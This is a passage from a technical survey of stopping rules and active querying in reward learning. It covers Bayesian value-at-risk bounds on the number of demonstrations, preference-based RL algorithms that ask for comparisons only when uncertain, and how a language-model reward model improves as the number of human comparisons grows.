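This procedure applies a 95% level to both uncertainty about what the person wants, which only demonstrations can reduce, and sampling error, which more computation can reduce. With 1,000 samples, the robot uses the 961st value as its bound, which is much closer in relative terms to the 950th. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest value is not a safe bound. The formula also assumes independent samples, but the usual sampling method produces runs of similar ones. For that reason, Brown and Niekum (2017), who introduced this type of bound in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,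 kept only every twentieth of 10,000 draws.

Each check takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to find the best policy for every sampled reward function. Five hundred samples for each of twenty demonstrations make 10,000 planning problems. A computer can solve these quickly on a small grid, but for a language model each one would be a full reinforcement learning run.

### Four simulated tasks

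Trinh and colleagues tested the rule on a grid world, a driving task, a lunar lander and guiding a robot past a pit of lava. The simulated teacher picked starting points at random and acted optimally from them. They compared the rule with two others adapted from work on labelling for classifiers. One stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. The other sets aside every few demonstrations as a test set and stops when the policy matches all of them.

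They scored each rule with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when a rule stops too early or continues after the true loss is within the limit. On the grid and driving tasks, the confidence bound scored close to 1 at every limit from 0.1 to 0.5 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the test-set rule. The unchanged-policy rule needed fewer still, by a median of 12%, but its F1 was much lower. A policy can stay the same because the last few demonstrations contained the same information. On the two continuous tasks, the confidence bound needed fewer demonstrations than either of the other rules.

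Across all the tests, the bound's F1 was significantly higher than the unchanged-policy rule's, but not significantly higher than the test-set rule's. Its advantage over the test-set rule is therefore that it needs fewer demonstrations.

Trinh and colleagues also tested a version for people who already have a working policy, in which the robot stops when it is confident of beating that policy by a set percentage. This version had an F1 score of at least 0.95, but on the grid and driving tasks it needed demonstrations in about 67% of the states. Both versions needed about 13% fewer states when the robot could request the next demonstration in the state with the highest value at risk.

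### The study with eleven people

Eleven people then taught a simulated robot on the grid and driving tasks, once with each stopping rule and without knowing which one was in use. The limit for the confidence bound was 0.3. Afterwards they rated how well the learned policy matched what they intended.

| | Confidence bound | Unchanged policy | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
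| Grid: rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant on both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not, and with eleven people the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The savings also depend on the settings of the other rules. The unchanged-policy rule ended the lessons after three demonstrations without a change, and requiring fewer would have ended them sooner.

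The confidence bound needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teacher. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative examples instead of random ones. This may also explain why the unchanged-policy rule, the quickest in the grid and driving simulations, was slower with people. An informative demonstration is more likely to change the policy, and each change restarts the wait.

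On average, 14% of the participants' actions on the grid and 8% in driving were not optimal for the reward function they were teaching. In a separate simulation with noisy teachers, the rule's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal, and its rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. But the number of demonstrations the robot asked for showed no clear trend as the noise rose. A teacher who makes more mistakes should have to give more demonstrations for the same confidence, so the lack of a trend suggests that the robot did not detect how unreliable its teacher was.

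### Why older bounds ask for millions of demonstrations

Earlier guarantees hold for every possible reward function, without a prior. A 2004 formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng gives the number of demonstrations as

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features, ε the permitted loss and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A later formula by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire replaces the first 2k with 18, so it gives a lower number only when there are more than nine features. With four features, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the two formulas give the figures that Trinh and colleagues report:

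| Formula | Loss limit of 0.1 | Loss limit of 0.3 | Loss limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 1,624,056 | 180,451 | 64,963 |
| Syed and Schapire | 3,654,126 | 406,014 | 146,166 |

The comparison exaggerates the gap because it applies the limit to the raw loss, while Trinh and colleagues' rule applies it to a normalised loss. If the best policy beat random actions by 5 units of reward, a normalised loss of 0.1 would be a raw loss of 0.5. Abbeel and Ng's formula would then require 64,963 demonstrations instead of 1.6 million.

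Brown and Niekum had earlier compared the two approaches on 200 random grid worlds. From one demonstration of 100 steps, their Bayesian 95% value-at-risk bound on the loss averaged 0.94. Syed and Schapire's formula needs 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the same loss. The Bayesian bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of the trials.

Most of the gap comes from what each method assumes. The older formulas use only how often the demonstrator encounters each feature, and they need those averages to be accurate enough for any reward function, however implausible. Brown and Niekum show the consequence in a driving simulator, using one demonstration of collision-free driving. A simple worst-case bound based on the same feature counts put the possible loss at 4.11 for a policy that deliberately hit other cars and 5.51 for a collision-free policy that preferred the right-hand lane.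 The safe policy had the higher bound because its use of lanes differed more from the demonstration. The Bayesian bounds were 2.44 for the dangerous policy and 0.85 for the safe one.

A Bayesian robot learns more from each demonstration because it treats every action as a choice. Suppose a person walks around a red square. The detour earns 0.5 more reward than walking through the square if red squares are bad, and 0.5 less if they are harmless. At β = 10, seeing the detour once multiplies the odds that red is bad by e⁵, or about 148. At β = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.65, so the robot would need to see ten detours to become equally sure.

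*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the expected number of demonstrations for a Bayesian learner whose teacher makes mistakes at a known rate. The learner asks for demonstrations where they should reveal most about whether its current actions are wrong. In one test, on a grid of 100 squares with four actions, a version of the method reached 90% confidence that its raw loss was below 0.1 within 50 queries. With β = 4, as in the test, and a discount factor of 0.9, the proven limit is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations, which guarantees that the learner will eventually finish but is too loose to help with budgeting.

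### When the model of the person is wrong

The 95% is a probability under the robot's model, so the bound is only as reliable as the prior and the assumed β. In the red-square example, a robot that assumes β = 10 when the true value is 1 gives each demonstration the weight of ten. Brown and Niekum tested this kind of error with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds were highly accurate when the assumed β was above 1 and no more than 10. When it was 50, they often fell below the true loss because the robot treated the random actions as deliberate. Earlier work had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators.

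People can also err in ways that no value of β describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias and found that wrongly assuming the standard model harmed reward learning far more than the biases did. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. A robot that assumes the standard model concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, and more demonstrations of the same kind would make it more confident in this wrong conclusion.

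*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, the error in the learned reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, which is some reassurance when that error is small. But the result doesn't cover the robot's confidence, and the robot can still be too sure of a reward estimate that is nearly right.

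Trinh and colleagues use a uniform prior over the weights, which gives little probability to a person for whom one feature matters a hundred times more than all the others. The bound can therefore fall below the limit before the demonstrations have ruled out such a person. Missing features are a more serious problem. If someone dislikes noise and no feature records it, none of the sampled reward functions accounts for noise, and the bound can fall to zero while the robot is still too loud.

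### A confidence target for comparisons

*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) applies a confidence target to comparisons in a system that helps a person find the best of several options. The person compares two options at a time and says by what factor one is better, which gives more information than just picking one. Fifteen options make 105 pairs, and the system is designed to stop long before the person has judged them all.

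After each answer, the system fits a score to every option on a logarithmic scale and identifies the current leader. It then limits the probability that choosing the leader would lose more than 5% of the best option's value:

P(loss above 5%) ≤ sum over rivals of F( −(gap + 0.051) / (s√R) )

The gap is the leader's estimated score minus the rival's, and 0.051 is the 5% tolerance on the logarithmic scale. The noise in the person's answers is s, and F is the cumulative Student t distribution, which allows for uncertainty about that noise. R measures how indirectly the answers link the two options. It is 1 if the only link is a direct comparison and 4 if it is a chain of four comparisons. Additional routes lower it. Each term is the probability that a particular rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance. Adding the terms overstates the total risk when several rivals are close, which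 can lead to more questions than necessary.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the method with seven drinks, a tolerance of zero and a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong choice. After six initial comparisons, water ranks first, coffee scores half as much and milk a quarter as much. The bound on the probability of a wrong choice is 0.353. Milk is further behind water than coffee is, but only a chain of four comparisons links it to water, so the two drinks each contribute 0.074 to the bound. The system then requests comparisons between water and its rivals. The bound falls to 0.143 after one answer and 0.049 after two, so the system stops after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

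In the main test, simulated people first made n comparisons, where n is the number of options. The system then requested up to 2n more, stopping once the bound was at most 10%. Each row covers 1,000 runs. A noise level of 0.5 means judged ratios are typically off by a factor of about 1.6.

| Options | Noise | Additional comparisons saved | Runs that met the bound | Share of those with a loss above 5% |
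|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 36% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 25% | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 17% | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 33% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 21% | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 11% | 28% | 9.5% |

The savings of 11–36% exclude the initial comparisons, and including them lowers the savings to 8–24%. Between 30% and 72% of runs reached the cap without meeting the bound, so in those runs the system could not establish with high confidence that its choice was good enough.

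The bound was wrong in 0.1% to 9.5% of the runs that met it, within the permitted 10%. At low noise, the rule was far too cautious and required extra comparisons, because its prior put the expected noise level at about 0.6. With a prior of 0.3, the system stopped earlier, but at the highest noise level the bound was wrong in 17.1% to 17.7% of the runs that met it. These results come entirely from simulations with independent errors, whereas real people get tired and repeat their mistakes.

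A smaller fixed budget would also have achieved much of the saving. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared their rule with fixed budgets at least as large as the rule's average. With the recommended prior, the rule found the best option significantly more often in only one of the six settings, and the fixed budget never did significantly better.

They also derive a guarantee that needs no prior, but it is as impractical as the older bounds for demonstrations. It certifies that an option that has won all its direct comparisons would still come first if the person judged every pair. In the simulations, 83–96% of such winners would still have come first, but with 11 or more options the guarantee certified at most 0.2% of the winners.

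### What a confidence target leaves out

A confidence target ignores costs and benefits, so using one can mean continuing to buy labels that cost more than they could save, as in the 80% example, or stopping too early. Suppose 10,000 robots will use the same policy, and the difference between the best policy and random actions is worth $100 over each robot's lifetime. The expected loss is 0.05, and the bound has just fallen to 0.29, below a limit of 0.30. The lessons end, even though the expected loss across all the robots is still $50,000.

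Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, make the same criticism of confidence targets in the tuning of machine-learning systems, where each evaluation uses computing time instead of human labour. Their rule stops when no further evaluation has an expected improvement worth the computing time. They prove that, with suitable ways of choosing evaluations, the expected loss plus total cost is no higher than if the developer had stopped after the first one. This guarantee is weak, but a confidence target doesn't provide it. Their rule usually matched or beat the alternatives, though two simple rules of thumb did better on two of the three image datasets in one benchmark. Unlike a confidence target, it also needs an exchange rate between computing time and accuracy, such as 1,000 seconds for one percentage point.

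As with agents penalized for observing rewards, finding the single best option takes the most labels when the top options are nearly equal. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, use comparisons to choose among settings for a language model, such as its system prompt, with 95% confidence of picking the best. In a simulation with 32 candidates, their method needed about 6,500 comparisons on average, while the other methods needed 15,000 to 23,000. They also prove that any method needs more comparisons when candidates are more similar. If one candidate wins 55% of comparisons against another, about 270 are enough to pick the better one with 95% confidence, but if it wins 50.5%, it takes about 27,000. A tolerance like the 5% in Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's rule avoids many of the comparisons needed to separate nearly equal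 candidates.

Value at risk also does not measure how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Suppose a policy has a 96% chance of a normalised loss of 0.05 and a 4% chance of a loss of 5, which is far worse than random. Its 95% value at risk is 0.05, so it would pass every limit that Trinh and colleagues tested, although its expected loss is about 0.25. Brown and Niekum note that other risk measures could replace value at risk, including conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst cases. For this policy, that average is about 4.

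A robot that uses the value-at-risk rule already has the sampled losses, so a developer who can put even a rough value on the task can check whether more demonstrations are worth their cost with almost no extra computation. The average sampled loss, multiplied by the value of the gap between the best policy and a random one, estimates the most that further demonstrations could save. If that is less than the price of one demonstration, the robot should stop, even if it has not reached the target.

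## Preference-based reinforcement learning that asks only when uncertain

A learner that keeps encountering new situations has no obvious point at which to stop collecting labels, because its existing labels may not cover a later situation. It can instead decide in each round whether to request a comparison. If it learns well, it requests many comparisons at first and fewer over time, so no one has to choose when to stop.

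Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) give a simple version, called AURORA, in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*. Each round brings a new context, such as a user's question, and several possible actions, such as candidate replies. AURORA keeps every preference function that fits the past answers well enough and finds the best action under each one. If the same action is best under all of them, AURORA takes it without asking. Otherwise, it requests a comparison between two of the actions that could still be best.

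If the best action beats every other by at least Δ in every context, the limit on the number of comparisons grows with 1/Δ² but only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Halving Δ can therefore quadruple the comparisons, while doubling the number of rounds adds very few. If near-ties keep occurring, AURORA may ask for a comparison every time, even though choosing the wrong action in a near-tie does little harm.

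Tracking every preference function that fits the data is usually computationally intractable. In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) randomly sample reward models instead.

### Asking when sampled reward models disagree

Wu and Sun's first algorithm, PR-LSVI, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each round has four steps:

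1. Fit the reward weights to the comparisons collected so far.
2. Add random noise to the weights, with more noise where there is less data, and find a good policy for the noisy reward.
3. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each, which gives two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂.
4. Draw pairs of plausible reward models, r and r′, and request a comparison only if they disagree enough about the two trajectories.

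The condition in step 4 is

E[ |(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)) − (r′(τ₁) − r′(τ₂))| ] > ε

If one sampled model puts τ₁ ahead by 0.5 and another puts it ahead by 0.2, their disagreement is 0.3. The algorithm averages this over many draws and compares the result with the threshold ε.

Step 3 uses two policies because trajectories from the same policy become increasingly similar as the policy settles, and comparing them would provide little information. The noise in step 2 keeps the policy changing for as long as the reward is uncertain.

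The sampled weights follow a normal distribution, so the average disagreement is about 1.13 times the standard deviation of the estimated gap. Suppose the reward has one feature, every pair differs by one unit, and the standard deviation after n comparisons is 1/√(1 + n). The algorithm then requests 127 comparisons before stopping if ε = 0.1, and 509 if ε = 0.05.

This condition depends only on how uncertain the gap is, not on which trajectory is ahead. If the sampled models all put τ₁ ahead, but by anywhere from 4 to 6 units, their average disagreement could easily exceed 0.1. PR-LSVI would then request a comparison that could hardly change its choice between the two. AURORA would not request feedback if the same action ranked first under every remaining preference function.

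### Regret against the number of comparisons

In the rounds where the learner doesn't ask, it may misjudge the gap by about ε, so over T rounds it can lose about εT. Each comparison it does buy reduces an uncertainty larger than ε, which limits the number of comparisons to about 1/ε². Wu and Sun set ε = T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, and leave out constants and logarithms:

regret ≈ T^(1−β), comparisons ≈ T^(2β)

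For a million rounds, the trade-off looks like this:

| β | Threshold ε | Regret | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Regret here excludes the cost of labels. No algorithm can improve on these exponents in the worst case. Sekhari and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order T^(1−β) needs at least order T^(2β) comparisons on some problem. Reducing regret to order √T, the best possible rate, can therefore require comparisons in a constant fraction of all rounds.

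Adding a price turns the trade-off into a rule for setting the threshold. If a comparison costs c in units of reward, the total is roughly εT + c/ε², which is lowest at

ε = (2c/T)^(1/3)

For a million rounds at c = 1, the threshold is about 0.013, which allows about 6,300 comparisons. If c rises eightfold, the threshold doubles and the number of comparisons falls to a quarter. The total grows as c^(1/3) T^(2/3), the same rate as for an agent that pays to see each reward.

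The constants left out of these formulas are large. Wu and Sun's limit on comparisons contains the fourth power of the number of features. With ten features, rewards between 0 and 1, and weights of length at most 1, the limit is about 37 million comparisons at ε = 0.1, even without the logarithmic factors. The theorem is a good guide to how the number of comparisons should change with the threshold, but not to how many comparisons to collect.

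A second algorithm, PbTS, extends the approach to reward models that are not weighted sums. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing one reward model and one model of the environment's behavior from their posteriors. The condition for requesting feedback and the trade-off in T are the same, but the guarantee now holds on average over the prior. Exact posteriors are hard to compute for large models, and Wu and Sun point to retraining on resampled data as a common approximation.

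### LRPO-OD: collecting behaviour first and asking in batches

An algorithm that may request feedback in any round needs an annotator on call throughout. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove this requirement with an algorithm called LRPO-OD. It stores pairs of trajectories until they contain enough new information, then sends out a batch of questions about them that people can answer in parallel.

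To measure information, it uses the matrix

W = λI + sum over pairs of x xᵀ

where x is the difference between the two trajectories' features, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small starting constant. The determinant of W grows as the pairs cover more directions in feature space. If people had labelled all the pairs, the volume of the region of plausible weights would be roughly proportional to 1/√det(W), so doubling the determinant would shrink that region by about 29%. The determinant depends only on the features, so the algorithm can compute it before anyone has answered.

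Once the determinant exceeds (1 + C) times its value at the last round of asking, LRPO-OD chooses which stored pairs to label. It repeatedly picks the pair that would raise the determinant most, and it may pick the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every stored pair once would give, or when it has made about as many picks as there are stored pairs. It then collects the answers, refits the reward and starts a new store.

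In an example with one feature, a starting determinant of 1 and C = 1, ten pairs that differ by only 0.1 arrive first, followed by one that differs by 1. Together they more than double the determinant, to 1 + 10 × 0.01 + 1 = 2.1, so the algorithm asks for labels. Labelling only the last pair would raise the determinant to 2, and labelling it again would raise it to 3, so two labels could replace eleven. This works only if the second answer is independent of the first, which probably requires a different annotator.

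The number of rounds of asking has a firm limit. Take ten features, 10,000 rounds, λ = 1 and feature differences of length at most 1:

1. The determinant starts at 1, and the ten diagonal entries of W add up to 10.
2. Each round adds at most 1 to that sum, so it ends at no more than 10,010.
3. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when the information is spread evenly over all ten directions. It is then (10,010/10)¹⁰ = 1,001¹⁰, or about 2^99.7.

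The determinant can therefore double at most 99 times, so the algorithm asks people for feedback in at most about 100 batches. A million rounds would raise the limit only to 166. If the algorithm waited for a tenfold increase instead of a doubling, the limit for 10,000 rounds would fall to 30, but the guarantee on regret would be about 2.2 times weaker.

This limits the number of rounds of asking but not the number of labels. In the worst case, people still label about 10,000 pairs, in 100 batches instead of one at a time. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues also applies to their own algorithm. The batches also vary widely in size: if the information is spread evenly, the first ones contain one pair each and the last contains about 670.

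Even 100 batches would be too many for a language-model developer whose vendor delivers six. To guarantee at most six batches in this example, the algorithm would have to let the determinant grow about 100,000-fold between batches, which loosens the regret bound by a factor of more than 200.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that must balance a pole, using the simulator's own reward function to generate the preferences. Over ten runs, three versions of the algorithm did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The version that chose its pairs by determinant performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than the others. The task is simple and no people took part, so the test is weak evidence of how many labels the method would save on text.

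A determinant has the same weakness as information gain. It rewards learning about every direction in feature space, including those that do not affect behaviour.

### How the choice of pairs moves the stopping point

A developer can choose all the pairs before anyone labels one if the choices don't depend on the answers. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) do this for a fixed budget of labels and prove that the resulting worst-case loss is within constant and logarithmic factors of the best possible. As with any fixed budget, the developer knows the number of labels in advance but can't adjust it in response to the answers.

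Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, compared several ways of choosing which pairs of replies to label, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a public set of human comparisons of chatbot replies. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it to score replies. Each method chose pairs in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs with different splits of the data.

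D-optimal design, which picks pairs by the determinant as LRPO-OD does, improved accuracy quickly at first and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs whose estimated scores are closest, started slowly but caught up later. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to the fact that D-optimal design does not use the answers, though their formula for it weights pairs by the current estimates.

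Both learning-curve shapes are misleading for a developer deciding when to stop. Other methods kept improving with the same number of labels at which D-optimal design went flat, so its plateau does not show that more labels would be useless. The slow start under uncertainty sampling could lead a developer to stop too early. Before stopping on a flat curve, it is worth buying one batch of labels chosen by a different method.

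Zhao and Jun's own greedy method combines the two signals. For each pair, it calculates

remaining uncertainty = confidence width − |estimated gap|

and labels the pair with the highest value. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 and a confidence width of 0.3 scores 0.1, so its winner is still in doubt. A pair with a gap of 0.8 and a width of 0.5 scores −0.3, which means its winner is settled even though its gap is less precisely known. On the helpful-and-harmless data, this method was the most accurate throughout. When the trained models had to pick the best of eight new replies, two stronger reward models used as judges also favoured its choices, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

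The learner can stop once every pair scores below zero on the same quantity. How soon that happens depends heavily on how it chooses pairs to label. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap g. A learner that always labels the pair with the widest confidence interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about d/g² labels before it can stop. The greedy method stops labelling each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs about d + 1/g². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, the first learner needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy method about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

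Half of those 200 labels go to the one pair where a mistake would mean a loss of only 0.1, so tolerating small losses would again save many labels.

Choosing pairs based on earlier answers also complicates the confidence calculation, because the formula that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if the choice doesn't depend on those answers. Their more elaborate algorithm therefore ends by collecting a second label for each comparison from its main phase. The greedy method avoids these extra labels, but its confidence intervals lose their formal guarantee.

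Uncertainty sampling can also fail outright. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs and 15 features, 40 of the pairs were hard and all depended on the same hidden direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these hard pairs, and even after 20,000 labels it left far more easy pairs unsettled than any other method. A developer waiting for every pair to be settled would have kept paying for labels long after the other methods had settled most pairs.

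Results are similar for language models that generate new replies during training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* fits a normal distribution to the last layer of a small reward model and uses it to choose which replies to compare. A larger reward model labeled the comparisons in place of human judges. The table shows accuracy on comparisons set aside for testing, with the active method at the best of five settings.

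| Comparisons | Random pairs | Actively chosen pairs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% | 1 |

With random pairs, 2,100 more comparisons brought no improvement, so a developer would have had good reason to stop at 1,400. With active selection, the extra comparisons still helped. However, the larger test is a single run, and picking the best of five settings on the test data biases the results in favor of the active method. The best setting also changed, from weighting strong and uncertain replies equally at 1,400 comparisons to considering only strong replies at 3,500. The paper suggests that exploration matters less once the reward model is accurate, but the five settings performed so similarly at 1,400 that the change could be chance.

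Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger effect. With a 9-billion-parameter model and simulated judges, their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary offline training on 200,000. They expect a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but that is an extrapolation. Choosing better pairs explains only part of the tenfold reduction, because the method also updates the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons.

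In their experiments, earlier continuous methods collapsed after a certain number of batches. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented the collapse, so the training method was the cause, but a developer looking at the curve could wrongly blame the additional labels. The algorithm chooses which replies to compare, but it still requests a comparison for every prompt, and the developer decides when to stop.

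### A threshold in place of a price

Algorithms that ask only when uncertain still need someone to set the uncertainty threshold. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.1 raises the predicted win rate from 50% to 52.5%. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner therefore ignores disagreements of up to about 2.5 percentage points near a tie, but the threshold doesn't account for whether resolving them would be worth the price of a label.

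In practice, researchers choose the threshold by trial. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) tests a method called ADPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons and requests a label only when the model's confidence in the winner is below a threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 1.0, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, with higher values leading to more label requests. At 1.5 and above, ADPO consistently beat the version that used every label, but lower thresholds did better on a test of truthfulness. Trying several thresholds requires no extra labels when the labels already exist. A developer buying them would have to pay for enough to cover the highest threshold, and would lose much of the saving.

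The formula ε = (2c/T)^(1/3) requires two missing inputs, the price of a label in units of reward (c) and the number of times the learner will act (T). A developer who has both could check whether a threshold found by trial is a sensible size. The developer should also raise the threshold when labels become more expensive, since none of these algorithms does so automatically.

### When a confident model is wrong

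A threshold on uncertainty is safe only if the learner is uncertain when it is wrong. In PR-LSVI, the uncertainty about a pair depends on the features of the pairs already labelled, but not on the answers people gave. In the one-feature example, the algorithm stops asking for labels after 127 comparisons, whether people agreed every time or answered at random.

Missing features cause the same lack of queries from the start, as with the robot that had no feature for noise. If two replies match on every recorded feature but one cites a source that does not exist, PR-LSVI never requests a comparison between them. AURORA has a related weakness, because the last remaining candidate action is the best one only if the true preference function was in the set the developer supplied.

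When ADPO is confident which response in a pair is better, it skips the human query and trains on its own prediction. Removing these predicted labels clearly lowered its average score, so they are useful when the predictions are mostly right. But training on a confident prediction that is wrong reinforces the mistake and makes ADPO less likely to request human labels for similar pairs.

One partial remedy is to tell the learner where it is overconfident. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people who teach a robot attend to some features and neglect others. Their method uses the teaching data to find the neglected features, asks for comparisons that target them, and explains to the person what each question is about. In simulation, its starting probabilities did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when the robot could ask only a few questions.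 The method can find a neglected feature only if it is on the robot's list of features.

These algorithms start requesting feedback again when behaviour changes in ways that the features record, because new combinations of features bring new uncertainty. This is an advantage over committing permanently to one action, which works only if a single action stays best. But if people's tastes change while the behaviour stays the same, nothing prompts PR-LSVI to request more feedback.

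A developer can test for such errors by labelling a small random sample of the pairs that the algorithm skipped. If the reward model gives the likely winner at least a 95% chance on each of 100 skipped pairs, people should disagree with it at most about five times. Fifteen disagreements would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and the developer should then start collecting labels again, even though the algorithm has stopped requesting them.

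## Pricing the next comparison for a language-model reward model

Chatbot developers buy comparisons in batches of tens of thousands, and they can start from published data curves to estimate what the next batch will add. Most of these curves show the reward model's accuracy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead measured how good a policy a developer can get from a given number of comparisons. They found that policy quality keeps rising with more data, but very slowly.

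### Policy quality against the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a small language model, paired the replies, and had the large reward model pick the better reply in each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To turn each small reward model into a policy, they used best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N replies to a new prompt and the policy returns the one that the small reward model scores highest. They used the large reward model's score for that reply as its true reward.

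With M comparisons, the highest gain in true reward closely followed

gain ≈ a + b√(log M)

For the smallest reward models, the √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M, 80.3% for one in √M, and 57.1% for a straight line. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, the √(log M) curve still explained 95.1%.

To see why the growth is slow, suppose the quality of each reply is a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and a policy that knows nothing about any other reply can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of 1,000 draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million averages only about 4.9.

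Whether the true curve follows log M or its square root hardly matters for a stopping decision. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.34, and going from 300,000 to 3 million raises it by 0.31. On either curve, each tenfold increase in spending on labels gives roughly the same improvement as the previous one, or slightly less.

The experiment probably makes the policy look better than it would in practice, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best N for each reward model using the true reward, which a real developer cannot see. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore reflects both more labels and more varied prompts, and its slope could differ for a project that collects one comparison per prompt. The study did not include human labels. It also did not include reinforcement learning,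 but a reweighting method that approximates its result gave nearly the same curves.

More comparisons help only if the developer also lets the policy move further from its starting model. In the theory, the gain grows with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where K measures how far the policy has moved. For best-of-N sampling, K is roughly log N − 1. With N = 1,000 and every reply suitable for every prompt, the theory predicts that extra comparisons stop helping somewhere between about 180 and 68,000. The theory explains the shape of the curve, but this range is too wide to help set a budget. The curve is so flat that even a factor of about 1.4 between the upper and lower limits on the gain corresponds to very different numbers of comparisons.

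### Fifteen million forum votes

Nobody has published a curve for judgements by paid annotators at a comparable scale, but people also express preferences for free. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the winner. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked the error on 12 test sets.

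The results depended on what the test measured. On tests of spotting deliberately flawed answers, the error kept falling as a power law for models of every size. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did. On tests of subjective preference, the error showed no trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that style partly explains this, because their models became less influenced by length and formatting as they trained, while some of the tests favour longer or richer answers.

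A developer could therefore conclude that the same data had stopped helping or that it was still worth collecting, depending on the test set. The test set should check for the mistakes the developer is paying to prevent.

Training first on free forum votes also changes how much paid labels are worth. Wang and colleagues trained further on human datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons, and found that starting from the forum-trained model helped most when human data was scarce, with gains above 10% on some subtasks. A developer who values human comparisons using a learning curve measured without this first stage could overestimate how many to buy.

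The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. The model saw each pair only once, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the drop. It happened in a single run, but no smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would have predicted it.

### The accuracy curves of 2020 to 2023

The older curves measure accuracy on held-out comparisons and are still useful because people supplied the labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

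Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to data from an early Anthropic assistant. For a reward model with P parameters and D comparisons of helpfulness, it reads:

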